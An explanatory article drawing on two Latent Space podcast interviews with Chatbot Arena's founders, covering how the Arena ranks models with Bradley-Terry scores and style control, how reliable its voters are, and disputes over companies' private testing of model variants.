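# Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos on the Latent Space podcast: how Chatbot Arena ranks AI models

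## What are the two interviews, and how did Chatbot Arena begin?

The Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines these votes into a leaderboard. Students in LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and Arena (2026) announced the current name, Arena, on 28 January 2026.

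Chatbot Arena's two leaders, Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, explained the project on Latent Space, a podcast for engineers who build with AI. The hosts published the joint episode, *In the Arena*, on 1 November 2024. Chiang was then a fifth-year doctoral student at Berkeley working on crowdsourced benchmarks. Angelopoulos, a year ahead of him, had spent most of his doctorate on theoretical statistics and the foundations of model testing. They probably recorded the episode around 21 September, since a host mentions news that the guests had announced "yesterday", and LMSYS's post with that news, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), is dated 20 September.

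Angelopoulos returned to the podcast alone in December 2025, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Latent Space reissued that interview on 6 January 2026, after a new funding round, as *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*. By then the project had become a company. A profile on the conference site AI Engineer, *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, lists Angelopoulos as chief executive and Chiang as chief technology officer. Angelopoulos was hiring at the time of the 2025 interview, whereas he and Chiang had asked listeners for volunteer programmers in 2024.

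### How a battle works

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*, the main paper on the platform. The site randomly picks two models and hides their names. Visitors ask whatever they like, without suggested prompts. Both models receive the same text, and their answers appear side by side. Visitors who cannot decide between them can keep chatting with both models before voting. They can vote for either model, a tie or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. Because a model can reveal its identity in conversation, the team filters out exchanges that contain the name of a model or its maker.

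Each of these comparisons is called a battle. The site uses the battles to estimate an Arena score for every AI model. It does this with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. Visitors can also chat directly with a single AI model of their choice, but this produces no comparison.

### From Vicuna to a voting site

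In the 2024 interview, Chiang traced the idea to a problem with the group's own product. In early 2023, Meta's LLaMA was a raw language model that few people knew how to turn into a chatbot. The students trained it further on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website called ShareGPT. They named the result Vicuna, which is mistranscribed as "V2" in the podcast's transcript. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a post from 30 March, the training used about 70,000 conversations and cost around $300.

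People were excited, but the students could not show how good Vicuna was. Chiang recalled the difficulty: "How do we even argue this model we trained is better than others?" As a stopgap, they had GPT-4 grade several chatbots' answers to 80 questions, two chatbots at a time. Vicuna earned 92% of ChatGPT's total, and LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". The published totals support that caution, because Vicuna's score depended on which chatbot it was paired with. GPT-4 gave its answers 704 points alongside those of Alpaca, a weaker model from Stanford, and 638 alongside ChatGPT's.

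Meanwhile, other groups were releasing new chatbots every week. The students added some of them to the Vicuna demo page, then built a page where visitors could compare two models side by side. Finally, they hid the models' names and asked visitors to vote. Chiang said they did this so that the community would decide and the students would not have to argue for their own model.

Voting began on 24 April 2023. On 3 May, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena*, with nine openly available models and 4,700 votes. Vicuna, the team's own model, came first with 1169 points, ahead of Koala, from another Berkeley lab, with 1082; plain LLaMA had 932. A team that ranks its own model first may be suspected of bias. Hiding the models' names from voters only partly addresses this, because the team also chose which models to include, and the first leaderboard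 left out the strongest commercial ones. By 25 May the team had added GPT-4, which ranked first in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023).

Angelopoulos recalled in the 2024 interview that the number of users fell after the launch and that at some point the project "did not look promising". The vote counts are consistent with this. LMSYS reported 27,000 votes for the four weeks to 22 May 2023, close to a thousand a day. By 7 December, the total in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) was 130,000, or roughly 500 a day for the months between, if the group counted votes the same way in both posts. Angelopoulos joined during this period, "a couple months in", to take over the statistics. He thought it was a cool project and had no idea it would become the standard test. Chiang credited the recovery to early momentum and to the growing rivalry between AI companies, each of which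 wanted to be number one.

The Arena separated from LMSYS, its parent group, in September 2024 and got its own website. Its leaders called the move a graduation, and LMSYS gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. Angelopoulos also thought it was unfair to LMSYS's other projects that people associated the name with the Arena. One of those projects was SGLang, which LMSYS's founders, Lianmin Zheng and Ying Sheng, had moved on to. The Arena became a company in 2025.

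### The case against static benchmarks

In 2024, one of the hosts asked why anyone would build a website that depends on voters when a new test would have been much easier. Language models are usually tested with a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Chiang replied that nobody knew how to score open-ended conversation automatically. A request for an email or a short story has no correct answer to check against.

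Angelopoulos put the point in statistical terms, saying "you cannot pre-annotate all the outputs of a generative model." Someone testing a program that recognises animals in photographs can label every picture beforehand. A chat model may produce any text, and the next model will produce different text, so a person or an automated judge has to assess each new answer. He granted that a static test can measure one thing very well, such as knowledge of historical facts, and that one could build fifty such tests. He did not see how a static test could cover everything people want from a chatbot, though he did not call it impossible.

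Chiang and colleagues distinguish two problems more clearly than the interview does. They sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether scoring relies on a correct answer or on preference. Fresh questions protect against contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, while votes allow scoring when there is no correct answer. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, nobody needs to label outputs in advance, however varied they are. The founders' argument is strong for emails, stories and advice, but much weaker for tasks with a verifiable result.

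Evidence suggests that preference ratings capture something exams miss. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a small LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while its score for open-ended answers, which GPT-4 graded out of ten, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. They concluded that developers should use both kinds of test. They also pointed out that a few thousand conversations can teach a model a style that judges like while barely improving its knowledge.

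Chiang's remaining reason for voting by pairs was that people find it hard to give an absolute rating and easier to say which of two answers is better. The main paper adds that no one can hold thousands of strangers to the same marking scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) later gave this choice solid support by analyzing 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. The share of votes for "both are bad", which is an absolute verdict, averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Individual voters also grew harsher over time. But in 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The study measured whether judgments stay stable, not whether people find them easy, but stability matters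 more for a leaderboard.

### The team's own static tests

Neither guest wanted to abolish static benchmarks. Chiang said in the 2024 interview that live voting costs more and that developers need fixed tests to see how well a model performs while they build it. Angelopoulos added that the Arena was not "uniformly better than all other benchmarks" but measured a different kind of performance. By then the group had made two static tests of its own.

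MT-Bench, from June 2023, has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories. One asks for a travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks the answers. To test whether it could replace human judges, Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. But when GPT-4 was shown two very similar answers and then the same two in reverse order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.

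One host described MT-Bench as a static version of the Arena, but the description fits Arena-Hard better, because its prompts came from Arena visitors, while the team wrote the MT-Bench questions itself. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 Arena prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. A language model then rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and the team discarded prompts and topics with low ratings. The final 500 prompts consist of two from each of 250 remaining topics. An AI judge compares a new model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, in both orders, for about $20.

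Among 20 leading models of April 2024, Arena-Hard could tell 87.4% of the pairs apart with statistical confidence, compared with only 22.6% for MT-Bench. Li and colleagues reported a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and the Arena's ranking in their summary; for those 20 models, the rank correlation was 93.2%. Developers could therefore forecast their models' place on the leaderboard at little expense. But Arena-Hard isn't an independent check on the Arena, because its makers judged it by how closely it reproduced the Arena's results.

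### Who votes

When asked in 2024 why people came, Angelopoulos said they wanted to use the models for free, and many used only the direct chat. The team could have limited free access to people who took part in battles, but it preferred what he called a big funnel, which meant letting everybody in and counting on some of them to start voting. Those who vote are enthusiasts, early adopters or people who like games. Chiang said 20 to 30% of the questions were about coding (the transcript has "polling questions"). Slides that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues showed at the ICML conference in July 2024 give a slightly lower share of 19%, or 280,000 coding votes out of 1.5 million. Angelopoulos accepted the skew and said the team did not claim that the Arena represented the world, only "the people that come and vote".

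The crowd has since grown. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and Arena counted more than 3 million by April 2025. In September 2025 LMArena reported over 250 million conversations, 3 million monthly users and 2 million votes a month. Three months later, in the 2025 interview, Angelopoulos estimated off the cuff that the site had five or six million users. He again gave 250 million conversations but said the site was adding tens of millions every month, so the true total must have been higher by then. In a post of 29 June 2026, *$100M in eight months*, he reported more than 700 million conversations, 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

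It is harder to tell whether the voters have become more typical. Angelopoulos said in 2025 that a quarter of the users did software for a living, and took this as a sign of diversity. He based such estimates on surveys and on the prompts people typed, and warned that those who answer surveys may differ from the rest. The figure can't be compared directly with Chiang's from 2024, because people who don't write software for a living also ask coding questions. The claims made for the Arena changed more visibly, and the modest wording of 2024 describes a self-selected crowd better than the later wording does. In the 2025 interview Angelopoulos spoke of giving the whole world a kind of "ground truth" about real use, and in June 2026 he compared the Arena to a democracy and wrote that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people".

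*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes the HUMAINE project, in which researchers paid 23,404 people £9 an hour to evaluate 28 models. To make the sample representative, they recruited people to fill 22 groups by place, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The panel covers only the United Kingdom and the United States, whereas the Arena had conversations in more than 100 languages by January 2024, though 77% were in English.

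### The crowd against experts

Enthusiasts can still be careless judges, and Chiang and colleagues tested for this in their 2024 paper. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or an older GPT-3.5 model, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the answers again without knowing which model had written which. These experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Crowd and experts agreed in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the battles against Llama and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement between crowd and experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

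The percentages make the crowd look somewhat more reliable than it was, because GPT-4-Turbo was so clearly the stronger model. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the time with the crowd and 89.4% with one of the experts. Two people who favoured it at those rates, but chose at random which battles it won, would still agree about 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The crowd and that expert actually agreed 72.8% of the time. Agreement with the other expert, and in the battles against GPT-3.5, was 5 to 12 points better than chance by the same rough estimate.

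A leaderboard can be accurate despite much of this noise, since it depends on the vote totals, not on every vote being right. The crowd and the experts picked the same winner in both match-ups, but the crowd saw a smaller gap. It gave GPT-4-Turbo 76.3% of the wins over GPT-3.5, while the two experts gave it 82.5% and 89.4%. The test also compared only clearly unequal models, so it didn't show how well voters judge models that are nearly equal, as those at the top of the leaderboard often are.

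## How do votes become a score, and what does style control change?

In the 2024 interview, Angelopoulos described the Arena score as the output of a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible results. Here, the regression predicts which answer wins the vote, based only on which two models wrote the answers. It gives each model a number, called a coefficient, which is larger for stronger models, and it chooses the coefficients that best fit all the votes.

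These coefficients are the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The chance depends only on the difference between their strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change it. The difference a − b is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. Multiplying it by about 174 converts it to the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points is a log-odds of 0.576, and a model with that lead should win about 64% of decisive votes, compared with 51.4% for a model with a lead of 10 points.

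At first the Arena used Elo, the chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. The team switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients because they are better for statistical estimation, according to the main LMSYS paper. Michigan Engineering (2025) dates the switch to December 2023 and reports a University of Michigan comparison of ranking systems. The researchers found that Elo rankings depended heavily on how people set the system up. But they found Bradley-Terry accurate only when all models had the same number of comparisons, and warned that it could overrate new models. They preferred Glicko, which some e-sports use.

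The Arena team showed closely matched pairs of models more often, to settle their order with fewer votes. To compensate for this uneven sampling, it gave each battle less weight the more likely its pair was to come up. In July 2025 the company introduced an improved version of this weighting, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Weighting can even out the influence of different opponents, but a new model's score stays uncertain until enough people have voted, so its confidence interval matters as much as its rank.

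The leaderboard used to show this uncertainty through shared ranks. A model's rank was one more than the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Since November 2025, Arena has given each model its own rank based only on its score, along with a "rank spread" that shows the best and worst ranks the intervals allow.

### Adding style to the regression

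People tend to prefer longer answers, and one of the hosts asked what the team did about such biases. Angelopoulos replied that it tried to measure them without judging whether they were good or bad. The regression can include coefficients besides those for the models. He said that adding one for the difference in length between the two answers would "suck out the predictive power of length" and keep it from affecting the models' estimated strengths.

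LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment, style control, in August 2024. Users had been asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. The team added four coefficients, for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + g × (difference in length) + similar terms for formatting

Style control divides each difference between two answers, such as their difference in length, by the total for both. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

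In an invented example, model A leads model B by 100 points, a log-odds of 0.576, and usually writes longer answers. If the length term accounts for 0.25 of that log-odds, the remaining 0.326 is a lead of about 57 points. A should then win 58% of decisive votes when both answers are equally long.

In the real data, length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). One unit of the normalised length difference was thus worth about 43 points, and one unit of the list difference about 5. The rankings changed considerably:

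| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with the full adjustment it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus, adjusting for formatting alone changed the rank more than adjusting for length alone, even though length has the largest coefficient. How far a model moves also depends on how unusual its style is.

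### When the adjustment goes wrong

Angelopoulos said that the method removes the bias "under certain conditions, not always verifiable ones". The most important condition is that length isn't correlated with anything else voters value. Suppose two models solve a maths problem and one shows its reasoning, which makes its answer longer but may also make it more likely to be right. A regression that includes length but not correctness will credit length with some of the votes the reasoning earned, and the better model will score too low. LMSYS gave much the same example and said it hoped to run randomised trials. If long answers instead tend to be padded and poor, the regression will underestimate how much voters like length for its own sake and remove too little of its effect.

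Such effects are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. The regression also omits quality, which is harder to measure than length, so the style coefficients may partly reflect it. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the method to emotional tone with the same caveat, since positive answers may also be better ones.

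The adjustment also assumes that style has the same effect for every question. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different effect in searches than in ordinary chat, and it ranked the search models without style control while it studied the difference. It is safer to read the adjusted ranking as a test of how much a model's rank depends on its style than as a measure of pure substance.

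Angelopoulos thought the team could adjust for cost or model size in the same way. Adjusting for size is harder than he suggested, because a model's size is the same in every battle, while the length of its answers varies. The model's own coefficient therefore already includes any effect of size, and it is almost impossible to separate that effect from the rest of the coefficient using the votes.

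### "There's no neutral choice here"

At the time of the 2024 interview, visitors had to select style control themselves. One of the hosts had expected it to become the default, since length seemed the most obvious thing to control for. Angelopoulos said the team was considering the change, but that making it meant "introducing your opinion." He suggested a poll. The host objected that having no opinion is an opinion too, and Chiang agreed that there was no neutral choice.

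Chiang had the better argument, because leaving out the adjustment is also a choice to count every vote for a longer answer as a vote for a better model. The team later adopted the host's view. When Arena made an exception for search on 26 August 2025, it wrote that it would be "defaulting this leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry", which implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. The changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and doesn't mention the switch, so it probably happened before then.

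Arena has since added coefficients for two biases that are easier to agree on. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of direct chats into battles, and since May the votes have counted towards the leaderboards. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The case for removing the left-side bias is much stronger than the case for removing the effect of length, since an answer is no better for being on the left.

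### Separate rankings for separate tasks

Chiang said in 2024 that users did not want a single leaderboard, because models are good at different things. Users also wanted to know what would happen if the team filtered out low-quality questions. The team spent a few months building a system that automatically sorts prompts into categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts. The team can then rank models using only the votes in one category.

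An overall score can hide large differences in how well a model does on easy and hard prompts. For LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), the team counted how many of its difficulty criteria each prompt met. As the number rose, Llama 3's win rate against other top models fell from the high 50s to the low 40s (in percent). People with simple questions and people with hard ones would have had good reason to choose different models.

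Arena can change a category's definition after people have voted. In October 2025 it removed prompts that only looked like code from the coding category, and applied the new rule to old votes. A month later it added an Expert category, which covers 5.5% of prompts, compared with about a third for "hard". Arena reports that expert prompts separate the models more sharply, but a narrower category has fewer votes.

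### Combining votes with fact-checks

In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, in response to the worry that a stylish answer can hide mistakes. For a sample of battles, software extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits one set of model strengths to both the votes and the fact-checks, with a default weight of 25% for the fact-checks.

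Like style control, the factuality ranking corrects for something that sways voters or that they miss, but the mathematics differ. Style control adds coefficients to explain the votes, while the factuality ranking adds a second set of results. Arena can therefore look for hidden errors directly and doesn't have to treat length or formatting as a sign of them.

The company checked over 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, 87% of the claims were true. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when factuality counted for more of the score. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level. Popularity and accuracy were only weakly correlated, which supports the earlier finding that voters overlook factual errors.

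Because the new measure uses averages, an answer with nine true claims and one false one can lose to an answer with a single true claim. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so Arena relies on human votes to penalize models that avoid making such claims. The 25% weight is a matter of opinion, as is style control.

### Can anyone repeat the result?

Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argued in an earlier Latent Space episode that arenas are not reproducible, an objection the podcast recalled in its introduction to the 2024 interview. She said that no one knows who voted for what, the same person might vote differently on another day, and people might ask better models harder questions.

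The last point hardly applies to the Arena, where both models get the same question and the voter doesn't know their names. A voter can ask harder follow-up questions after a good first answer, but conversations in the team's early data averaged only 1.3 turns. Fourrier was right that nobody can repeat a particular vote under the same conditions. The confidence intervals account for chance differences between votes, but they can't show whether a different group of voters would have different preferences.

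In August 2024, LMSYS published a log of 1.8 million battles, without the text of the conversations, so that others could recalculate the ranking from the same votes. When the Arena became a company, it stopped maintaining the public copy of its code. It released public code again in December 2025 with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that calculates its leaderboards. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, anyone can now audit the leaderboard with this code and the published data. But Arena releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method more thoroughly than the published scores.

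### Was the leaderboard saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate them. Angelopoulos said in 2024 that many people had suspected the Arena was saturated, because several models were at about the same level. Then OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Angelopoulos said it "crushed the benchmark", with a big gap over its rivals, and Chiang saw the clearest gains in maths and technical questions. Angelopoulos concluded that a comparative ranking has no maximum score, so a model that is better than the rest can still come out ahead.

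The votes support him for that period. In their study of unchanged models, Chen and colleagues calculated that a typical model from the Arena's August 2024 battles would score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. But his argument has a gap, because voters may reach a limit even though the scale has none. If they can't see which of two excellent answers is better, their votes will split evenly, however much one model has improved. o1's results showed that voters had not reached this point in technical subjects, but not that they never would. The sharper differences that Arena found with expert prompts suggest that ordinary questions reveal less about the best models.

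The host also mentioned critics who thought it unfair to compare o1 with models that spend less time reasoning. Angelopoulos replied that the leaderboard had always compared unequal models, ranking tiny ones alongside huge ones. He and Chiang suggested that they could control for response time as well.

### Do scores drift?

One of the hosts, who kept his own chart of Arena scores, said that the August version of GPT-4o had fallen from about 1290 to 1260 in a few months, though he said he might have made a mistake. Chiang said that the scores of fixed versions usually vary little after release. Angelopoulos added that the team could calculate how much variation to expect and should investigate anything larger. A new model's score may fall because luck raised it early on and the effect shrinks as more votes come in, especially if its maker picked the model from several versions in preview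 testing.

Chen and colleagues found that the voters themselves changed, which is a deeper problem. The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged model pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen of the 2,231 pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all 14, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend. It was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers controlled for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts. It also persisted after they accounted for website changes. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and the later newcomers arrived, the harsher they were from their first vote. Voters were no stricter just after seeing a strong model, which suggests that expectations changed gradually. The researchers could not tell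 whether people had raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws.

The relative judgments were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% confidence interval allows for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the whole period, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, when it at first fell by as much as 9.4 points, though this is based on few votes and a small set of early models. The share is also an average, so it could hide opposite changes in individual pairs of models.

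The order of the models can therefore stay the same while the gaps between their scores shrink. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Under that rule, a model that wins two-thirds of decisive votes leads by about 83 points if 70% of votes are decisive, but by only 66 points if 56% are. These percentages are illustrative, but the share of decisive votes fell by about as much in 2024. Someone comparing point gaps from different years could think the models had become closer in quality when voters had instead become stricter.

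## Can companies or voters manipulate the ranking?

The Arena lets companies collect votes on unreleased models under code names, a practice known as preview testing, or private testing to its critics. In the 2024 interview, Angelopoulos counted these models among the project's pivotal moments. One of the Latent Space hosts then raised a common suspicion that a company could test five anonymous models and release only the one that scored highest.

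Chiang answered that the team wanted to help the labs, which were struggling to evaluate their own models, as well as the public. Angelopoulos granted that picking the best of several noisy scores leads to the winner's curse, in which the winning score tends to overstate the model's quality because the choice favours lucky models as well as good ones. But he said simulations had shown that the effect was small for five variants compared with the ordinary variation among voters.

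Angelopoulos also said the team could account for it in the confidence intervals. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so with five intervals the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which here means using five 99% intervals. He said the Arena could do this "immediately tomorrow" but was not doing it at the time. Finally, he argued that people keep voting after the release, so the new votes eventually outnumber the ones that decided the choice.

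### The winner's curse in numbers

Suppose a company tests several equally good variants, and each score has a standard error (a typical random error) of 5 points. The winner has 3,000 votes from testing and collects another 30,000 after release. The early votes then make up one-eleventh of the total, so their error affects the final score only one-eleventh as much.

| Variants tested | Average overstatement at release | After 30,000 fresh votes | Corrected 95% interval at release |
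|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ±9.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.5 | ±12.9 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 0.9 | ±15.6 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 1.0 | ±16.5 |

Angelopoulos was right that the error is small and temporary for equal models. The Bonferroni correction would help less than it seems. It widens the interval without lowering the score, and the Arena now ranks models by score alone, so the correction would change a model's rank spread but not its rank.

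Even a temporary error can matter, because companies advertise a model's rank at release, when the error is largest. Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

Real variants also differ. If voters particularly like the tone of one variant, later voters will probably like it too, and the new votes will confirm its high score. Angelopoulos's argument accounts for luck, but not for a model tuned to voters' taste or for the value of the data, since every variant brings the company more of the questions that Arena visitors ask.

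### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta gave critics a clear example of such tuning on 5 April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417, second on the leaderboard. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation and had not released. That version's answers were longer and chattier than the public model's, and full of emoji.

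LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said that style and tone had been an important factor in the votes. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena also said it was updating its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. The public version of Maverick came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

The winner's curse can't explain the fall from second place to 32nd, because the two versions were different models and voters really did prefer the unreleased one. A rule that the ranked model must be the released model would have prevented the misleading impression, but more votes would not have corrected it.

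### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of the Arena so far. Some of them worked at the research lab of Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They studied about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers.

The Arena leaves private models out of the data it publishes, so the researchers collected their own sample of battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the unnamed models who had made them, which can produce wrong attributions. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, plus 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that can read images. They found none from academic labs.

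The researchers tested what a company gains from several attempts by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's image-reading models without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The researchers then estimated each company's share of the data. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Private variants increase a company's share. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

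Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of the sampled battles, while Reka, a small company, reached at most 3.3%. These daily samples contained only 100 to about 200 battles, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be chance. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

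To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with Arena conversations making up a different share of the training material for each. On Arena-Hard, the Arena team's static benchmark, the win rate against a Llama model of similar size rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with a 30% share and 49.9% with a 70% share, more than doubling overall. Scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not improve, at 66.5% with no Arena data and 65.9% with a 70% share. The training therefore helped with the kind of question that Arena visitors ask, but not with general knowledge.

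In the 2025 interview, Angelopoulos said the Arena aims to be a benchmark that is "constantly fresh" and does not suffer from overfitting, which here means learning to do well on the Arena without getting better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. Most prompts were new, so memorising old ones would not help a company much. The training experiment is a stronger objection, because a model can learn what Arena visitors tend to ask and like without seeing the same question twice.

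The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This limits Angelopoulos's argument about fresh votes, because a model that leaves the rotation early keeps much of any early lead it gained by luck.

### The Arena's reply

LMArena answered the paper point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies, which were about 20 to 27 points on either side and overlapped. Chance would often produce a gap as large as the one they found. But the experiment still illustrates the problem, because a company that can submit the same model twice and keep the better score gains from chance.

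The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. LMArena objected that this number depended on how much the researchers had chosen to let the simulated models vary, not on real Arena data. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

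LMArena's estimate matches the table above. An appendix to the paper gives 17.7 points for the same case of 50 equal models, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the figure. An exact calculation with the researchers' standard error of 6.3 points gives about 14, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone can add.

They mainly disagree about variants that differ in quality. In another of the paper's examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best-scoring of 50 would finish about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would reflect voters' actual preference for that variant, and about 4 would be luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias. LMArena argued that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one.

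LMArena has the better statistical argument, since voters' real preference for one model over another is not a measurement error. But a higher-ranked model is better only in the sense that the Arena's voters prefer it, as they did Maverick's experimental version. The researchers' point about fairness also holds, because a company that chooses from 27 variants has an advantage over an equally good company that submits one model, even if every score is accurate.

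LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It did not dispute the count of Meta's variants.

It also denied that the testing was undisclosed, since its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear. Outsiders also could not see how many variants a company had tested to get a score.

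LMArena also promised to mark retired models and to label some scores "provisional" until the models had received 2,000 new votes after release. The label would apply only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, so it would not have covered the host's example of five. The researchers had asked LMArena to go further by limiting the number of variants and publishing every variant's score. LMArena replied that it publishes results only for publicly available models.

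### What the researchers corrected

Angelopoulos called the paper unscientific in the 2025 interview with Latent Space. His first example was its claim that only 9% of the models sampled were open source. He said the split between closed and open models was "more like sixty forty". In its written reply, LMArena said the paper's figure was 8.8% and the correct figure was 40.9%.

The difference seems to come mainly from how "open" is defined. Proprietary models have 61.4% of the data in the researchers' later slides, and open-weight models have 29.7% in their abstract. That leaves about 9% for strictly open-source models, whose licences allow free use and modification. If open-weight models count as open, as Angelopoulos assumed, the researchers' figures also show a roughly sixty-forty split between proprietary and open models. The 9% figure was misleading for anyone using the broader definition,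 but correcting it does not affect the findings on private testing.

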